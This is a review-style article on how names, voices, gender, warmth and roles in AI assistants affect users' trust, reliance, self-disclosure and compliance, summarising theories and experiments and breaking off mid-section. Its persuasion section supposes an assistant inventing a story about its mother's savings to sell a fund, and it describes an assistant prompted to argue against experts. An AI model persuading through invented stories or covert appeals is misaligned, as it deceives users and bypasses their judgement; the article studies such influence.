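# How names, voices, gender and personas in AI assistants affect trust, disclosure and compliance

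## What a persona cue is and how its effects are measured

AI assistants are programs that people question and instruct in ordinary language. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, define the advanced kind as artificial agents that plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa are older, simpler assistants. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Almost all of these products have a persona, which is the character the system presents through its name, voice, gender, role, backstory and manner of speaking. In companion apps, which mainly offer a continuing relationship with an AI character, the persona is most of the product. A persona cue is one feature of a persona that a developer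 can change while keeping the rest the same.

A financial advice program could have two versions. One is called "bot#156", has a picture of a computer and replies in terse, procedural sentences. The other is called "David", has a photograph of a person and replies in a friendly tone with some small talk. Both give the same advice, so if users trust David more, the reason has to lie in the presentation. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, built versions like these for an online experiment with 1,256 people.

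### Kinds of cue and how developers set them

The two versions differ in name, picture and manner of writing. A name is an identity cue, as is a stated gender or a claimed role such as "nurse" or "financial adviser". A picture is an appearance cue. Small talk and tone are part of conversational style, which covers how the assistant words things. Reani and colleagues also include timing in this category, such as the dots that signal a pause for thought. If the assistant speaks aloud, its voice is a fourth kind of cue, which includes pitch, tempo and the gender that listeners hear.

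Other researchers classify cues differently. Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, reproduce a chart of more than fifty cues under the headings verbal, visual, auditory and invisible (the last includes response time). The chart lists the name twice, as something the agent says and as a tag on the screen. Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, divide cues into perceptual, linguistic, behavioural and cognitive, where "cognitive" means signs of reasoning such as self-correction or an admission of doubt. These differences matter when comparing studies, because "verbal" cues may include the name in one study but not in another. Changing a single cue can also create more than one impression, as when renaming a program from "bot#156" to "David" makes it sound both human and male.

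Developers can set these cues in several ways. The easiest is the system prompt, written instructions that the model receives before the conversation and that users usually don't see. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used prompts to give AI agents either a supportive or a contrarian persona. The prompts had four parts: general rules of behaviour, rules on style and tone, limits on reply length, and rules for staying in character. Such prompts rely heavily on adjectives. In a count of research papers on conversational agents, *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) found "helpful" in 17 papers, "empathetic" in 15, and "concise" and "friendly" in 12 each.

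To build the character in more deeply, a developer can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the desired personality. Dregger and colleagues note that fine-tuning takes more resources than prompting, but that the effects of prompting are hard to predict. For a spoken assistant, the developer also picks a synthetic voice. The interface adds the name above the chat window, the picture, the typing indicator and the delay before a reply. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) combined interface cues with prompting. They gave a chatbot the name "Alex" (with local equivalents in other languages), a human emoji and an uneven response speed, and used the system prompt to make it warm and ask follow-up questions.

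### What researchers measure

| Term | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived human-likeness (in research papers, "perceived anthropomorphism") | How human the system seems to a user | Questionnaire |
| Social presence | The feeling of being in contact with someone and not something | Questionnaire |
| Trust | A stated belief that the assistant is competent (cognitive trust) or well-meaning (affective trust) | Questionnaire |
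| Reliance | Acting on the assistant's output, whatever one says about trusting it | Whether the user's decision moves towards the assistant's answer |
| Compliance | Doing what the assistant asks or recommends | A purchase, a donation, a completed request |
| Self-disclosure | Revealing personal information to the assistant | Personal details in the conversation |
| Attitude change | A shift in an opinion or belief | Agreement with a statement before and after |

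Reliance and compliance overlap when an assistant makes a recommendation, but they differ in other cases. A user who copies a dosage figure from an assistant is relying on it, while a user who uploads a bank statement because the assistant asked for one is complying.

Trust scores cannot stand in for all the behaviour in the table. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had 37 people discuss four questions with an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer, and showed them the right answer after each conversation. These people rated the assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but still followed it in 61% of cases on a fifth question. Each person had felt least sure about that question, which probably explains much of the result. In a later experiment with the same treatment, the last question was one that people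 had answered correctly and with confidence, and the rate was 21%, so people may rely on a source they think poorly of when they have no firm answer of their own.

A user can also give David the highest rating for honesty and still not move their savings. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they trusted human experts highly but relied on them little, because social barriers kept them from asking for help. They reported low trust in AI but high reliance on it. These are self-reports, not records of behaviour, but other evidence also suggests that trust and reliance can differ. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between scores on a trust scale and the tendency to follow an AI system's recommendation, which means the trust scores account for about 18% of the variation in that tendency.

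Inconsistent definitions of trust add to the problem. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which is closer to an intention than a belief. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it.

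A user who gives the same answer as an assistant may have held that answer all along, so most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a sequential design, in which the participant answers, sees the advice and then answers again. Their review also distinguishes reliance from *appropriate* reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. A cue that makes people follow every recommendation raises reliance, but it improves their decisions only where the advice is better than their own judgement. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes that chat logs from real products record what users type next but reveal little about their private beliefs and later decisions.

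### Persuasion and manipulation

Suppose David points out that the recommended fund charges 0.1% a year and the user's current fund charges 1.5%. The user can check both figures and decide whether the difference matters. This is persuasion by reasons, which, by the test in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny.

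Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Suppose David instead writes that he put his own mother's savings into the fund. The mother and the savings are invented, and the story persuades by appealing to family feeling, which has no bearing on whether the fund is any good. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) adds that manipulation is often covert, and that the most effective kinds leave people unaware of how their judgement changed.

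Many persona cues are hard to classify as either manipulation or legitimate influence. An assistant's human name, for example, gives customers no reason to buy a fund, so if the name increases sales, it does so without giving them a reason. Yet the name is in plain view and may involve no lie. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* limits the term "manipulation" to influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, which would exclude a name chosen because it was easy to remember. A stricter definition, based only on whether the influence works by giving people reasons, would include that name if it increased sales. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. An experiment can show that a name changed a decision, but the data alone cannot establish whether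 the change amounts to manipulation.

### Random assignment and measured perception

People who choose a chatty assistant already differ from people who choose a terse one. They may be lonelier, younger or more at ease with technology, so comparing the two groups' trust would mix these differences with the effect of the chattiness. Random assignment removes this problem. A computer decides by chance which version each person uses, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. If their trust then differs by more than chance would explain, the version caused the difference.

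Reani and colleagues combined two names, two pictures and two writing styles into eight versions, and randomly assigned each participant to one. Only about 157 people saw each version, but the comparison for each cue can use all the participants. For example, roughly 628 people met "David" and 628 met "bot#156", with the pictures and writing styles balanced across both groups.

Some experiments change several cues at once, so their results can't be attributed to any single cue. Araujo's 2018 study, described in *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), combined the human name "Jamie" with informal language, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues changed name, emoji, tone and response speed together. Live language models add a further complication, because an instruction to be warm can change more than warmth. The more humanlike chatbot in the Schimmelpfennig study wrote longer replies without being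 told to, and its users wrote more in return, so some of the apparent effect of style may be an effect of length.

Many papers report that people who find an assistant more human also trust it more. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because perceived human-likeness is a user's reaction, not something the researchers assigned. Reani and colleagues found that it correlated at 0.39 with cognitive trust and at 0.59 with affective trust, but the cues they randomly assigned made no detectable difference to either. Both findings can be true, because the correlations could arise without human-likeness increasing trust. Some people readily see human qualities in all kinds of objects, and the same people may be quick to trust. Trusting an adviser could also lead a user to see it as more human. And each participant filled in both questionnaires minutes apart, so a habit of giving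 high ratings would raise both scores.

Reani and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that the cues work indirectly, by first making the program seem more human, but they concede that their design cannot establish the causal order. Xiao and colleagues distinguish the cues, which designers build in, from the human qualities that users project onto the system in response. The randomised comparison is the relevant one for anyone deciding whether to allow a human name or photograph, because a developer or regulator can directly change only the cues.

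### Reading the numbers

One of the two main units for reporting results is the percentage point (pp), which measures shifts on a scale from 0 to 100 and gaps between two percentages. Jones and colleagues found that AI advisers won people over in 83% of conversations and human advisers in 65%, a gap of 18 pp. The same gap is a relative increase of 28%, which sounds larger, so it helps to check which figure a paper quotes. In the same study, people's confidence, measured from 0 to 100, moved 39 pp towards the AI adviser's position and 23 pp towards the human's.

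Questionnaire scores have no natural unit, so researchers often divide the difference between two group averages by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. The result is Cohen's d. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A more concrete reading starts from two people drawn at random, one from each group. If scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread σ, the averages lie dσ apart. The gap between the two people's scores then averages dσ, with a spread of √2·σ, because the variation of both people goes into it. The chance that the person from the higher group scores above the other is therefore

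Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its middle. With no effect the chance is 50%. For d = 0.2 it is about 56%, and for d = 0.5 about 64%. A small effect thus says little about any one user. It can still matter in a product with a very large public, where one extra percentage point of compliance means ten thousand people in every million.

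Percentage points (pp) and Cohen's d do not convert at a fixed rate. A shift of 5 pp is d = 0.5 if the standard deviation of individual scores is 10 points, and d = 0.17 if it is 30.

Cohen's d also helps interpret results that show no effect, which are common in this field. In the experiment with David and bot#156, the friendly writing style raised perceived human-likeness by d = 0.18. Even if the correlation of 0.59 between human-likeness and affective trust were entirely causal, this would raise affective trust by only about 0.18 × 0.59, or d = 0.1. An experiment with about 628 people per group would miss an effect of that size more often than detect it. The lack of a detected effect on trust is therefore evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

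Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had participants entrust points to the chatbot in a game with real incentives. The number of points entrusted to the most and least humanlike versions differed by d = 0.002, and a separate test, designed to show that two groups are nearly equal, let the researchers rule out effects of 0.2 or more. People did send more messages to the most humanlike version (d = 0.25). A random user of that version had about a 57% chance of sending more messages than a random user of the least humanlike one.

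## Why a name or a voice might change behaviour: the theories

In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, users sent more messages to the most humanlike chatbot but did not trust it more. Whether that is surprising depends on why a name or a friendly tone would affect people. Researchers mostly rely on six theories, which overlap in places and contradict each other in others.

### Computers as social actors

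People saw minds in even the early, crude conversational programs. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, introduced ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning users' statements into questions. If a user typed "I'm unhappy", the program asked whether coming there would help them not to be unhappy. Many users credited it with understanding and interest, even when they knew it had neither, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term, noticed that many users avoided questions likely to confuse the program, apparently to keep up the illusion, so some of what looked like belief may have been closer to play.

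Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and Youngme Moon proposed that people automatically apply social rules to a machine that uses language, responds to them or fills a human role, even while denying that a computer deserves such treatment. This theory is known as "computers are social actors" (CASA). In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argued that everyone does this and that thinking does not stop it. They reasoned that because only people could talk for nearly all of human history, the brain never evolved a separate way of handling machines that do.

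The classic test concerns politeness. People tend to rate a teacher more kindly to the teacher's face than to someone else. In a 1994 experiment, a computer taught students facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. The program had no name, face or voice and referred to itself as "this computer". With ten students in each group, ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. Nass, Moon and Carney also reported the pattern in two experiments with 30 people each, one using text and the other voice.

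Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the 1994 experiment with 132 people, following the original scripts. Ratings averaged 5.7 on both computers (d = −0.03). The original difference was roughly d = 1.5, which is very large, but samples of 20 easily produce exaggerated estimates. The replication's groups had 74 and 58 members, so the standard error of d is about √(1/74 + 1/58) ≈ 0.18 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.3. This rules out an effect close to the original size, but not a small one.

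Heyselaar's explanation is that computers were more of a novelty in the early 1990s, when even daily users mostly wrote documents and emails, and a computer that praised its own teaching was strange. Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have been polite on both machines because people now assume all computers share data. The scores give this some support, since 5.7 is close to the "polite" score from 1994 and well above the "honest" one. But students on different continents, nearly thirty years apart, may use rating scales differently.

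Other researchers have narrowed or revised the theory. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that CASA should still hold for chatbots because they are an emerging technology. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revision in which people gradually learn separate social habits for machines. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the original experiments typically used single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, whereas today's assistants are personalised. These amendments are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute because its defenders can blame any failed prediction on people's familiarity with the technology.

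If novelty drives the effect, people should become less polite to assistants as they use them more. In *Mind your manners*, Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025) had 1,684 people complete text tasks with a conversational AI that had no icon, a robot icon or a human face. Politeness fell over time, faster than in a benchmark set of conversations between humans, and the human face slowed the decline. Yet once the analysis adjusted for other differences, daily users of AI were slightly more polite than others, whereas a wearing-off of novelty should have made them less polite.

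A more direct test compares how people treat machines and other humans. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, pooled 146 studies in which the human and machine partners performed equally well. The difference was close to zero for behaviour that shows trust, such as relying on a partner under uncertainty (Hedges' g = −0.02, read like Cohen's d). But people were much less generous and helpful towards machines (g = −0.65), for example when sharing money in games. *One size fits all?* likewise found less considerate behaviour towards robots than towards humans. These results contradict the strong version of CASA, which requires people to treat machines as people across the board.

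People's beliefs about their partner can also matter. In an experiment by Schechtman, participants had a text conversation with a scripted program, and those who thought they were talking to a person in the next room did much more to build a relationship. But when Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed was either a chatbot or a human, their feelings afterwards depended on how supportive the replies were, not on whether they thought the partner was human. These mixed results fit a weaker form of CASA, in which certain cues trigger certain social habits. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* therefore examines which configurations of a computer make it a social actor again.

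### Social presence and commitment

Under CASA, a person can be polite to a computer without feeling that anyone is there. In social presence theory, that feeling is central. A name, a greeting or small talk strengthens it, which makes refusing awkward. Telling "David" that you won't answer his survey feels faintly rude in a way that closing a web form doesn't, and some people will agree just to avoid feeling rude.

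Commitment adds to the pressure to comply, because people like to appear consistent. In a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, researchers telephoned housewives and asked a few questions about household products. Three days later they asked to send a team to go through the women's cupboards for two hours. Women who had answered the questions were about twice as likely to agree as women who heard only the large request. The wish to appear consistent should be stronger when there seems to be someone to appear consistent to, so the theory predicts that a small request will do more to increase agreement to a later, larger one when the chatbot feels like a person.

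For a persona to work in this way, the cue must increase social presence, and social presence must increase compliance. The evidence for the first step is fairly good. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026), a near-replication of a 2019 experiment, found that a human-sounding style still increased social presence, which in turn improved people's attitude to the brand, though the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

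The second step is harder to establish because researchers can randomly assign a name but not a feeling. In the pooled results from Zhou and colleagues, people felt less social presence with machines than with humans (g = −0.28) and were less generous towards them, but relied on them about as much. This may mean that presence matters more for requests and favours than for advice. To test the theory, a chatbot could ask users for a favour, with half able to ignore the request and half having to type a refusal. If the theory is right, a human name should make more difference to those who have to type.

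### Similarity attraction

People tend to like others who resemble them, and to listen to people they like. If the same is true of assistants, the best persona depends on the user. A brash assistant should do well with brash people and badly with timid ones. In line with this, Moon and Nass reported in 1996 that people with dominant personalities preferred a computer that used strong, assertive language. Evidence that one persona suited everyone equally, or that people preferred their opposites, would count against the theory.

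A more recent test used accents. In *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*, Jones and Zellou (2024) gave 85 American students, all native speakers of American English, a spoken tutoring app with either an American or a Castilian Spanish accent. The students rated the American-accented tutor as more competent, knowledgeable and helpful, but did not remember more of the facts it taught. Similarity attraction could explain these ratings, but so could a general prejudice against foreign accents, which listeners with Spanish accents might share. The ratings also fit the theory imperfectly. Liking should be the first thing to change, but likeability was the only one of the four ratings where the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07).

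### Stereotypes and role congruity

Role congruity theory holds that people judge someone more favourably when the stereotype of their group fits the job. The theory predicts that a female voice will help an assistant on topics people associate with women and hurt it on topics they associate with men.

One of the founding CASA experiments tested this idea. Nass, Moon and Green (1997) had 40 people use computers with male or female voices. They removed every other hint of gender and did not hide that the voices came from machines. Participants rated female-voiced computers as more knowledgeable about love and relationships, and male-voiced computers as more knowledgeable about technology.

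A pattern like this can disappear from an average. Suppose that a match between voice and topic adds 5 points to a rating out of 100, and a mismatch takes 5 away. The female voice then leads by 10 points on relationships and trails by 10 on computers. Over both topics together, the two voices score the same. The effect appears only in the interaction, which is the difference between the two gaps:

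10 − (−10) = 20 points.

The theory thus predicts no average effect of gender if the topics are balanced and the stereotypes are equally strong. An experiment with a single topic could find that a female voice helps or hurts, depending on the topic.

Jones and Zellou tested the interaction between voice gender and topic by giving each student a male voice on one topic and a female voice on the other. They found no average effect of gender and no reliable interaction, though helpfulness ratings leaned in the predicted direction (p = 0.08). The test was fairly weak because no student heard both voices on the same topic, so the interaction could show up only as a difference between students, which is harder to measure. For competence ratings, the interaction's standard error was nearly twice that of the average gender effect (0.09 against 0.05).

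Jones and Zellou suggest that gender norms may have changed since 1997. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Ernst and Herm-Stapelberg, in which people found a female-voiced assistant more likeable but less competent than a male-voiced one. This is an average effect, so a general stereotype about women explains it better than role congruity does. Listeners also may not hear the gender that the designer intended. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, cite research in which some people regarded female-voiced assistants as neutral or as something else.

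### The machine heuristic

The machine heuristic is the rule of thumb that machines are accurate and neutral and do not judge people. A user may feel, for example, that "bot#156" earns no commission and will not gossip. Human cues weaken that impression, so the theory predicts that users will rely more on a plainly mechanical persona for facts and answer its embarrassing questions more honestly.

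Some evidence supports the first half of this prediction. Hedrih (2023), in *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks*, describes an experiment in which people conformed more to an AI when counting, which has one right answer, and more to a human when deciding what images meant.

Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) summarises four experiments in which the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni compared humanlike and robotic agents. In a trivia task, the more humanlike people found the agent, the less they changed their answers to match it. This is a correlation with people's own ratings, so it can't show that human cues caused the resistance. In a task about moral choices, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you, people liked the humanlike voice better but followed the robotic one more. This result fits poorly with a simple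 division between factual and subjective tasks, because moral choices have no agreed right answer. In a driving simulation, the most realistic of the experiments, people did not consistently obey either kind of agent, so the university's conclusion that "robotic beats relatable" for safety is stronger than that experiment supports.

CASA and the machine heuristic predict opposite effects of human-like cues on self-disclosure. Suppose a health app asks users how much they drink, and its assistant has a human name and makes a few personal remarks. CASA predicts that users will reveal more because of reciprocity, the habit of answering one personal disclosure with another. The machine heuristic predicts that they will reveal less, because the same cues make the app seem like someone who might disapprove.

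Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment in which people revealed more to a chatbot they believed was human. Kleinert (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when it was labelled as human. The extra disclosure in the first study is evidence against the machine heuristic, at least in that setting. Both results are also evidence against the strong form of CASA, under which it shouldn't matter whether people think their partner is human.

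Zhou and colleagues found almost no difference in self-disclosure to humans and machines across nine studies (g = 0.025, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.21). Two opposite effects could be cancelling out in this average: reciprocity could lead people to disclose more to humans on everyday topics, while fear of judgement leads them to disclose more to machines on shameful ones. To test this fairly, researchers would randomly vary both the human cues and the sensitivity of the questions. They would also tell every participant that the assistant is an AI, because believing that a partner is human is a much bigger change than seeing a human name on a known program.

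### Expectancy violation

People judge an assistant's performance against their expectations, which human cues may raise. When an assistant called David forgets what the user said two minutes ago, the lapse is more disappointing than the same one from bot#156. *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026) applies this idea to collaborative writing, using timing and visual cues to make an AI writing partner seem more human. The better-known "uncanny valley" theory is related but narrower, covering the unease people feel at almost-human figures with small flaws.

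A simple formula shows how the same cue can help one product and harm another:

V = P + b − k · max(0, E − P)

Here V is the user's evaluation, P is the assistant's actual performance, E is the performance the user expected, b is any extra liking from human cues, and k is how heavily the user penalises a shortfall. Suppose Bot#156 and David give identical advice and k is 0.5. For Bot#156, b is 0 and E is 60, while for David, b is 3 and E is 70. If both perform at 80, David scores 83 and the bot 80. If both perform at 50, David scores 43 and the bot 45, because David falls further below what the user expected.

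The theory therefore predicts that errors disappoint people more when an assistant is humanlike than when it is mechanical. An experiment in which the assistant never makes a mistake cannot test this. If the theory is right, human cues should also become more useful to developers as their models improve, because the models will make fewer errors.

Another of Scott-Sharoni's experiments fits this account. People played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Those who played with the humanlike agent became less cooperative over time, while those who played with the robotic agent stayed steady. But CASA can also explain this, since retaliating against a partner who lets you down is a social rule. To tell the two theories apart, researchers would need to test an assistant that makes mistakes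 without betraying the user, so that there is nothing to retaliate against.

### Predictions that could fail

| Theory | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computers are social actors | Human cues trigger social rules such as politeness and reciprocity, even in people who deny it | People follow these rules with humans but not with a humanlike assistant |
| Social presence and commitment | Cues that increase social presence make requests harder to refuse | Social presence rises but compliance does not |
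| Similarity attraction | A persona works best on users who resemble it | The same persona works best for everyone |
| Role congruity | The effect of gender reverses with the topic, with no average effect across balanced topics | A well-powered study finds no interaction, or the same gender wins on every topic |
| Machine heuristic | Human cues reduce reliance on factual tasks and disclosure of embarrassing facts | Human cues leave both unchanged or increase them |
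| Expectancy violation | Errors cost a humanlike assistant more | The same error costs both kinds of assistant equally |

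## Experiments on names, pictures, roles and conversational style

In their experiment with "David" and "bot#156", Reani and colleagues varied the name, picture and writing style independently, so the results can show which of these cues matters.

### A financial adviser in eight versions

The participants, over 90% of them American, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. A panel beside the chat showed suggested messages, which kept the conversations similar. The chatbot finished by recommending an investment. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how human the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its advice.

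The table compares everyone who saw the human version of a cue with everyone who saw the machine version. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the cue had no effect.

| Cue | Perceived human-likeness, human version | Perceived human-likeness, machine version | Difference | Cohen's d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 4.00 | 3.71 | 0.290 | 0.18 | .005 |
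| Picture | 3.95 | 3.75 | 0.204 | 0.13 | .050 |
| Name | 3.86 | 3.85 | 0.007 | 0.005 | .934 |

The name made no detectable difference to how human the adviser seemed. With more than 600 people on each side of the comparison, this estimate is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.2 points. The photograph had a small, borderline statistically significant effect, and the friendly style had a slightly larger one.

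Cues can also work differently in combination. The fully human version scored 0.57 points above the fully mechanical one (d = 0.35). It scored 0.65 points above a version with David's name and face but a machine's procedural sentences, so a name and face seem to add little when the writing doesn't match. But the 0.65-point gap was the largest among 28 pairs of fairly small groups, so it is probably an overestimate. Differences between the eight versions explained only 1.6% of the variation in perceived human-likeness.

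Neither the individual cues nor their combinations had a significant effect on trust (across the eight versions, p = .60 for cognitive trust and .28 for affective trust). Yet according to the paper's abstract, "anthropomorphism indirectly reduces risk perception by increasing both cognitive and affective trust". "Anthropomorphism" here means the participants' own ratings of human-likeness, so the claim is based on correlation. It comes from a statistical model that links these ratings to trust, and trust to perceived risk, with the direction of each link assumed.

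Even if every link were causal, the effect of a cue would be tiny by the time it reached perceived risk. The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points. Each extra point of human-likeness went with 0.218 points more cognitive trust, and each point of cognitive trust went with 0.32 points less perceived risk. Multiplying these gives

0.29 × 0.218 × (−0.32) ≈ −0.02 points

on a seven-point scale. The overall correlation between human-likeness and perceived risk even ran the other way (0.10), so people who found the adviser more human thought its recommendation slightly riskier. The abstract describes one path through the model, and other paths outweigh it.

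This experiment is good evidence that a name or a photograph does little to raise stated trust. It can't show whether either changes what people do, because no participant had to decide whether to invest.

### A favour for a chatbot

An experiment published in 2021 came closer to measuring behaviour. It predates today's assistants but remains one of the clearest cases of human cues increasing compliance. German volunteers asked a bank's chatbot whether their debit card would work in the United States. After answering, the chatbot asked them to help improve it by filling in a questionnaire that would take five to seven minutes.

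Half the participants used a plain version of the chatbot. The other half used "Alex", which greeted them, called itself "I", asked how they were and responded to their answer with some sympathy. The researchers also tested the foot-in-the-door technique, which uses a small request to make people more likely to agree to a larger one, as in Freedman and Fraser's telephone calls to housewives. Half the users of each version first had to rate the chatbot from one to five stars. The table shows how many then agreed to the questionnaire.

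| | No small request first | Star rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 63% | 77% |
| "Alex" | 84% | 95% |

Without the star rating, 63% of people complied with the plain chatbot and 84% with Alex, an increase of a third. The researchers wrote that the human cues made people almost four times as likely to comply, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds of complying rose about threefold, from 63 to 37 up to 84 to 16, or almost fourfold after statistical adjustment. The gap of 21 percentage points is still large for a name and some small talk, but the estimate is imprecise. With about 38 people in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 40 points.

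The design has several weaknesses. The researchers excluded 97 of the 308 people who started because those 97 failed at least one check, such as whether they remembered the chatbot giving its name or asking how they were, so the results describe people who noticed the cues. The request also differed slightly between versions. Alex asked for help to improve itself, while the plain chatbot asked for help to improve the interaction. People who said yes also had nothing more to do, because the conversation ended there whatever the answer.

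The evidence for the foot-in-the-door technique is weaker still. The researchers excluded 22 people who refused to give a star rating, but could not exclude similarly unhelpful people from the groups that weren't asked for one. If the four groups were equal in size and all 22 would also have refused the questionnaire, agreement after a star rating would fall from about 86% to 67%, below the 74% among people who went straight to the questionnaire. The true effect could lie anywhere between these two estimates.

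The experiment also tested whether social presence strengthens the effect of an earlier commitment, as the theory predicts. The results showed no reliable sign of this. But the test was weak, because 84% of Alex's users agreed even without the small request, which left little room for an increase.

### An adviser called Alex

Another study also used the name "Alex", this time for a financial adviser. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments by the marketing researchers Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky on whether people would rather take financial advice from a partner or from an AI. In the first, 301 people in relationships imagined inheriting $10,000 and chose between a safer and a riskier fund. They then received advice to switch funds, and were more willing to follow it when it came from their partner than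 when it came from an automated adviser.

The second experiment, with 298 people, added an automated adviser named Alex. People were as willing to follow Alex as they were to follow their partner, and they trusted both more than the unnamed adviser. Affective trust accounted for most of the difference in the statistical analysis.

This is hard to reconcile with the results for David, where a name made no detectable difference to human-likeness or trust. One explanation is that Alex was compared with an adviser that had no name, while David was compared with "bot#156", which at least identifies a particular program. The format may also matter. Hermann and Alberhasky's participants responded to an imagined situation, where a name is one of the few things to go on, while Reani and colleagues' participants had a conversation with the adviser and could judge it by much more, including what it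 said.

Chance is also a possible explanation. Only one of the four experiments tested the name, and it had about 100 people in each group. An experiment of that size would miss a gap of d = 0.25 more often than detect it, so it can't establish that Alex and a partner are equally persuasive. Hermann also cautions that people may act differently when the money is real.

The last two experiments, with 445 and 376 people, tested AI in a different role, as a tool that a human partner used to prepare advice. Participants followed this partner as readily as one who had not used AI, and preferred both to an AI alone. Having a person deliver the AI's advice thus increased participants' willingness to follow it as much as the name had, without changing the AI's persona.

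### Warmth and tailoring

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) measured both an opinion and a decision. They invented a city, Harborview, that plans to build a flood barrier. Experts recommend setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. The 407 British participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant instructed to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

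All versions of the assistant used the same counterarguments. A warm version praised the user's questions and added emojis. A tailored version said it would explain things in terms of the user's job, studies or hobbies, and drew its analogies from them. A third version did both, and a fourth did neither. The table shows the average drop, in points, in people's confidence in the experts.

| | Not tailored | Tailored |
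|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| Warm tone | 4.0 | 8.2 |

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone lowered persuasion by nearly 8 points, after adjustment for differences between participants. With both, persuasion was 3.6 points below the plain assistant's level, a gap that chance could explain. Adding warmth to tailored answers gave a slight and unreliable benefit, and averaged over tailored and untailored answers, warmth had no reliable effect. Testing warmth only on untailored answers would have suggested that it harms persuasion.

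The researchers offer several explanations but tested none of them. Emojis may make an adviser look less competent. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words were not about the budget, so they may have diluted the arguments. Personal references may also seem odd in a cold tone and natural in a warm one. Only the last explanation readily explains why the two cues worked better together than apart, since tailoring added the same number of words to warm and neutral answers.

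The pattern needs replication before anyone builds on it. The researchers calculated that their sample could reliably detect an effect of about 9.5 points, but the measured effects of the single cues were closer to 7. When a sample is too small to detect an effect reliably, significant results tend to overstate the true effect.

Decisions hardly differed between the versions. Of the 291 people who had first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after the conversation, and the rate stayed between 54% and 60% across the assistant's styles. Only 11 of the 116 who had first rejected it switched to approving it. A shift of a few points in confidence may be too small to change many yes-or-no answers. The experiment had no group that read the counterarguments without an assistant, so it can't show how much of the 57% came from the arguments alone.

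The warm style did not significantly increase trust either, although people noticed it, rating warm answers 5.4 out of 7 for warmth and neutral ones 4.5. Two kinds of trust did predict persuasion, but in opposite directions. People who thought the assistant honest and unbiased moved further from the experts, while those who felt comfortable relying on it moved less, once the analysis held the other kind of trust constant. Both results are correlations, and participants gave the ratings after making their decisions.

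### Experts, friends and machines

An assistant can convey a role without claiming a job title. For *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) wrote two versions of a conversation about coffee and heart health. In the friendly version, the assistant warned that unfiltered coffee can "mess up your cholesterol levels". In the scientific version, it called filtered coffee "less atherogenic", meaning less likely to clog arteries. In a separate test, people usually took the scientific assistant for a health expert and often took the friendly one for an online health influencer.

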